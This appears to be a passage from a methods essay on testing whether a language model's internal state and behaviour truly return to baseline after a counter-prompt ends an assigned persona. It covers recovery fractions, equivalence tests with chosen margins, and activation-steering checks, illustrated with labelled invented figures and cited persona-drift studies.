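A reading taken immediately after the counter-prompt may not hold in later turns. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that telling a model not to mention a concept can make that concept more accessible. The effect appeared immediately and grew stronger when more text followed the instruction, although repetitive text helped suppress it. The study tested concepts, not personas, but its findings are a good reason to take readings after, say, 1, 5 and 20 further turns.

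A counter-prompt's effects can also fade at different rates. In *ContextEcho*, the reminder kept the model's score for manner close to the maximum for about 100 messages, but its benefit for formatting fell from 12.9 points to 3.3 over a similar number of messages.

Asking a test question changes the conversation, which could affect every later reading. *ContextEcho* avoids this by copying the conversation at each chosen point, asking the question only in the copy, and discarding the copy. Researchers could use the same method to ask one copy about eggs and another about ships, to see whether a subject that suits the pirate persona brings it back.

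*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) offers a possible method for comparing how a model enters a persona with how it leaves one. The method takes the activations at the first token of consecutive answers and groups the changes by whether the model enters a state, stays in it or leaves it. It then finds the rotation that best maps the earlier activations onto the later ones. The study covers hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, so someone would first have to show that the method works for personas.

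### The recovery fraction

Readings along different directions have different scales. To compare them, researchers can calculate how much of the persona's effect has disappeared:

recovery fraction = (reading after the message − persona reading) / (baseline reading − persona reading)

A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means a full return. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average reading is 10 at baseline, 2 with the pirate persona, 6 after the placebo and 9 after the counter-prompt. Then

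placebo: (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5

counter-prompt: (9 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.875

The counter-prompt removes 87.5 percent of the shift, but a placebo prompt that asks for metric units removes half of it. The counter-prompt's own contribution is therefore only 37.5 percent of the shift. A study without the placebo would attribute the full 87.5 percent to the counter-prompt.

The recovery fraction can exceed 1. In *ContextEcho*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 for Assistant-like manner after filler text, 0.83 after a long coding session and 3.00 once the reminder was added. Its recovery fraction is therefore (3.00 − 0.83) / (1.47 − 0.83), or about 3.4. The model ended up much further toward the Assistant end of the scale than at baseline, although *ContextEcho* describes this as restoring the Assistant's manner. A strongly worded counter-prompt could also push a projection well past its baseline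 value, which wouldn't count as a return to baseline either.

The recovery fraction is unreliable when the persona barely changes the reading. If the baseline is 10 and the persona reading is 9.5, a chance movement of 0.5 in the reading after the counter-prompt changes the fraction by 1. A direction with such a small change can't be used to measure recovery, even if it steers the model well.

An average can hide differences between runs. If the baseline is 10, an average of 9 after the counter-prompt could mean that every run is close to 9, or that seven runs in eight have returned to 10 while one is still at 2. In the second case the counter-prompt fails completely one time in eight, so a report should show the individual runs as well as the average.

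### Showing that a difference is small

If the difference between the counter-prompt arm and the baseline isn't statistically significant, the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from this result that the model has returned to baseline, as many studies would.

With the same invented averages of 10 and 9, a standard deviation of 2 and only five runs per arm, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.4 to 1.4. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also includes a residual shift of 3.4, more than 40 percent of the persona's original effect. A non-significant result therefore doesn't prove that the state returned to baseline, and smaller experiments are more likely to produce one even when a shift remains.

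Small samples can give a drift measurement the wrong sign. At one point in a coding session, *ContextEcho* measured a drift of −1.00 for DeepSeek V3 with five replies per arm, but +0.44 when it repeated the test with 125. Missing outputs had also distorted the earlier figure.

An equivalence test requires evidence that the internal state returned to baseline. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference from baseline they will treat as negligible. They can claim a return only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, which is equivalent to passing two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level.

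With 60 runs per arm, the calculation for the example is

standard error = 2 × √(1/60 + 1/60) = 0.37

90 percent interval = −1 ± 1.65 × 0.37 = −1.6 to −0.4

If the margin is 1, this experiment doesn't show a return to baseline, because the interval extends to −1.6. It does show that some difference remains, since the interval excludes zero, but that difference could be smaller or larger than the margin.

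Suppose that the quoted-persona arm averages 9.1. The difference between it and the counter-prompt arm is −0.1, with an interval from −0.7 to 0.5, which lies entirely within the margin. The counter-prompted model would then be equivalent to one that had only proofread a pirate's speech, which is a good result for most purposes. This would not show that it is equivalent to a model that had seen no pirate text.

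Sixty runs per arm is a reasonable minimum in this example. If the model had returned to baseline, an experiment of that size would show it about 72 percent of the time, and one with 100 runs per arm would show it about 94 percent of the time. The runs need to be separate conversations, because sixty samples from one transcript count as a single run when the reading is taken just before the reply.

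The choice of margin can decide the result of an equivalence test. *ContextEcho* used one to check whether compacting the context resets drift. Across 169 compactions, the average change was −0.03 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.074 to 0.019, inside a margin of 0.08 fixed in advance. This is good evidence against a full reset, but the average drift was only about 0.165 points, so the interval still allows for a 45 percent reduction in drift.

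Each persona direction needs its own margin, which could come from steering. If steering a baseline model 1 unit along a pirate direction has no detectable effect on its behaviour, but 2 units produce some pirate talk, a margin of 1 unit is defensible. A claim that the model has returned to baseline along all the directions requires the test to pass for every one.

### Whether a residual shift has consequences

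A residual shift may have no effect on the model's later behaviour, so researchers can begin by checking whether it predicts that behaviour. Within the counter-prompt arm, they would take a reading on the inserted egg reply in each conversation, then ask about ships in a copy of that conversation. If conversations with larger residual shifts produced more pirate talk, the shift would have some predictive value. The comparison has to stay within one arm, just as correlations for persona vectors have to hold within a prompt type. The reading should also predict relapse better than the earlier transcript does, since a more elaborate pirate persona earlier in the conversation could cause both the larger shift and the relapse.

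The choice of later questions affects what the test can detect. Asking the model who it is revealed the hidden shift in the Paul case, but would have missed most of the drift in *ContextEcho*. Average drift across six models there was only 0.09 points on questions about identity, compared with 0.63 on questions about the model's relationship with the user. A retraction also doesn't show that a model has left its role, since *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that models playing historical figures often retracted a false claim while remaining in character.

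Scoring the answers is also difficult. Sun and colleagues tried to design a behavioural test that didn't depend on surface features, but simple features such as length still separated their examples, so they stopped before human annotation. In the pirate test, a judge might rate short replies as more Assistant-like regardless of their content. Researchers should check whether reply length alone can distinguish the arms.

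To test whether the shift causes the behaviour and doesn't just predict it, researchers have to remove the shift. In the example, they would add 1 unit along the measured direction after the counter-prompt, bringing the reading from 9 to 10, and see whether pirate talk became less common in answers about ships. They would also subtract 1 unit in conversations without a persona and see whether this produced any pirate talk. Repeating both tests with random and label-shuffled vectors of the same size would show whether any disturbance has a similar effect.

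If removing the shift changes later behaviour, the shift mattered even though the egg reply looked normal. If it doesn't, the shift may only be a record of the earlier pirate persona. But a negative result could also mean that the steering was too weak or applied at the wrong layer, so it is convincing only if the same method can change behaviour in the persona arm.

*ContextEcho* reports a negative result of this kind. The researchers steered Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis after a long coding session. As they increased the dose, the projection moved back toward the Assistant, but the judge's score for Assistant-like manner fell by 0.24 points. This is evidence that a projection can return without the behaviour returning. It isn't strong evidence that the axis is irrelevant, because the experiment used only one layer and four doses, including zero, while Lu and colleagues had to intervene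 at several layers at once to get a useful effect. The researchers also didn't check whether steering had made the text less fluent.

The study did not measure whether the reminder itself changes the projection, but most of the materials needed to test this already exist. Qwen 3 32B has open weights and a published Assistant Axis, and it drifted in all 57 of the study's coding sessions. Someone could insert either the reminder or a placebo after each session and record the projection on the same reply in both cases. This would test recovery from drift, not from an assigned persona.

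Only a closed model's developer, or someone the developer gives internal access, can record its activations, edit its key-value cache or steer it. Outside researchers therefore can't show whether the internal state returned to baseline, but they can still run all five arms, insert identical earlier replies and compare the answers over many later turns. If an answer differs from baseline, the counter-prompt didn't fully restore the state. Even if every answer matches, there may be a residual shift that those questions didn't bring out.
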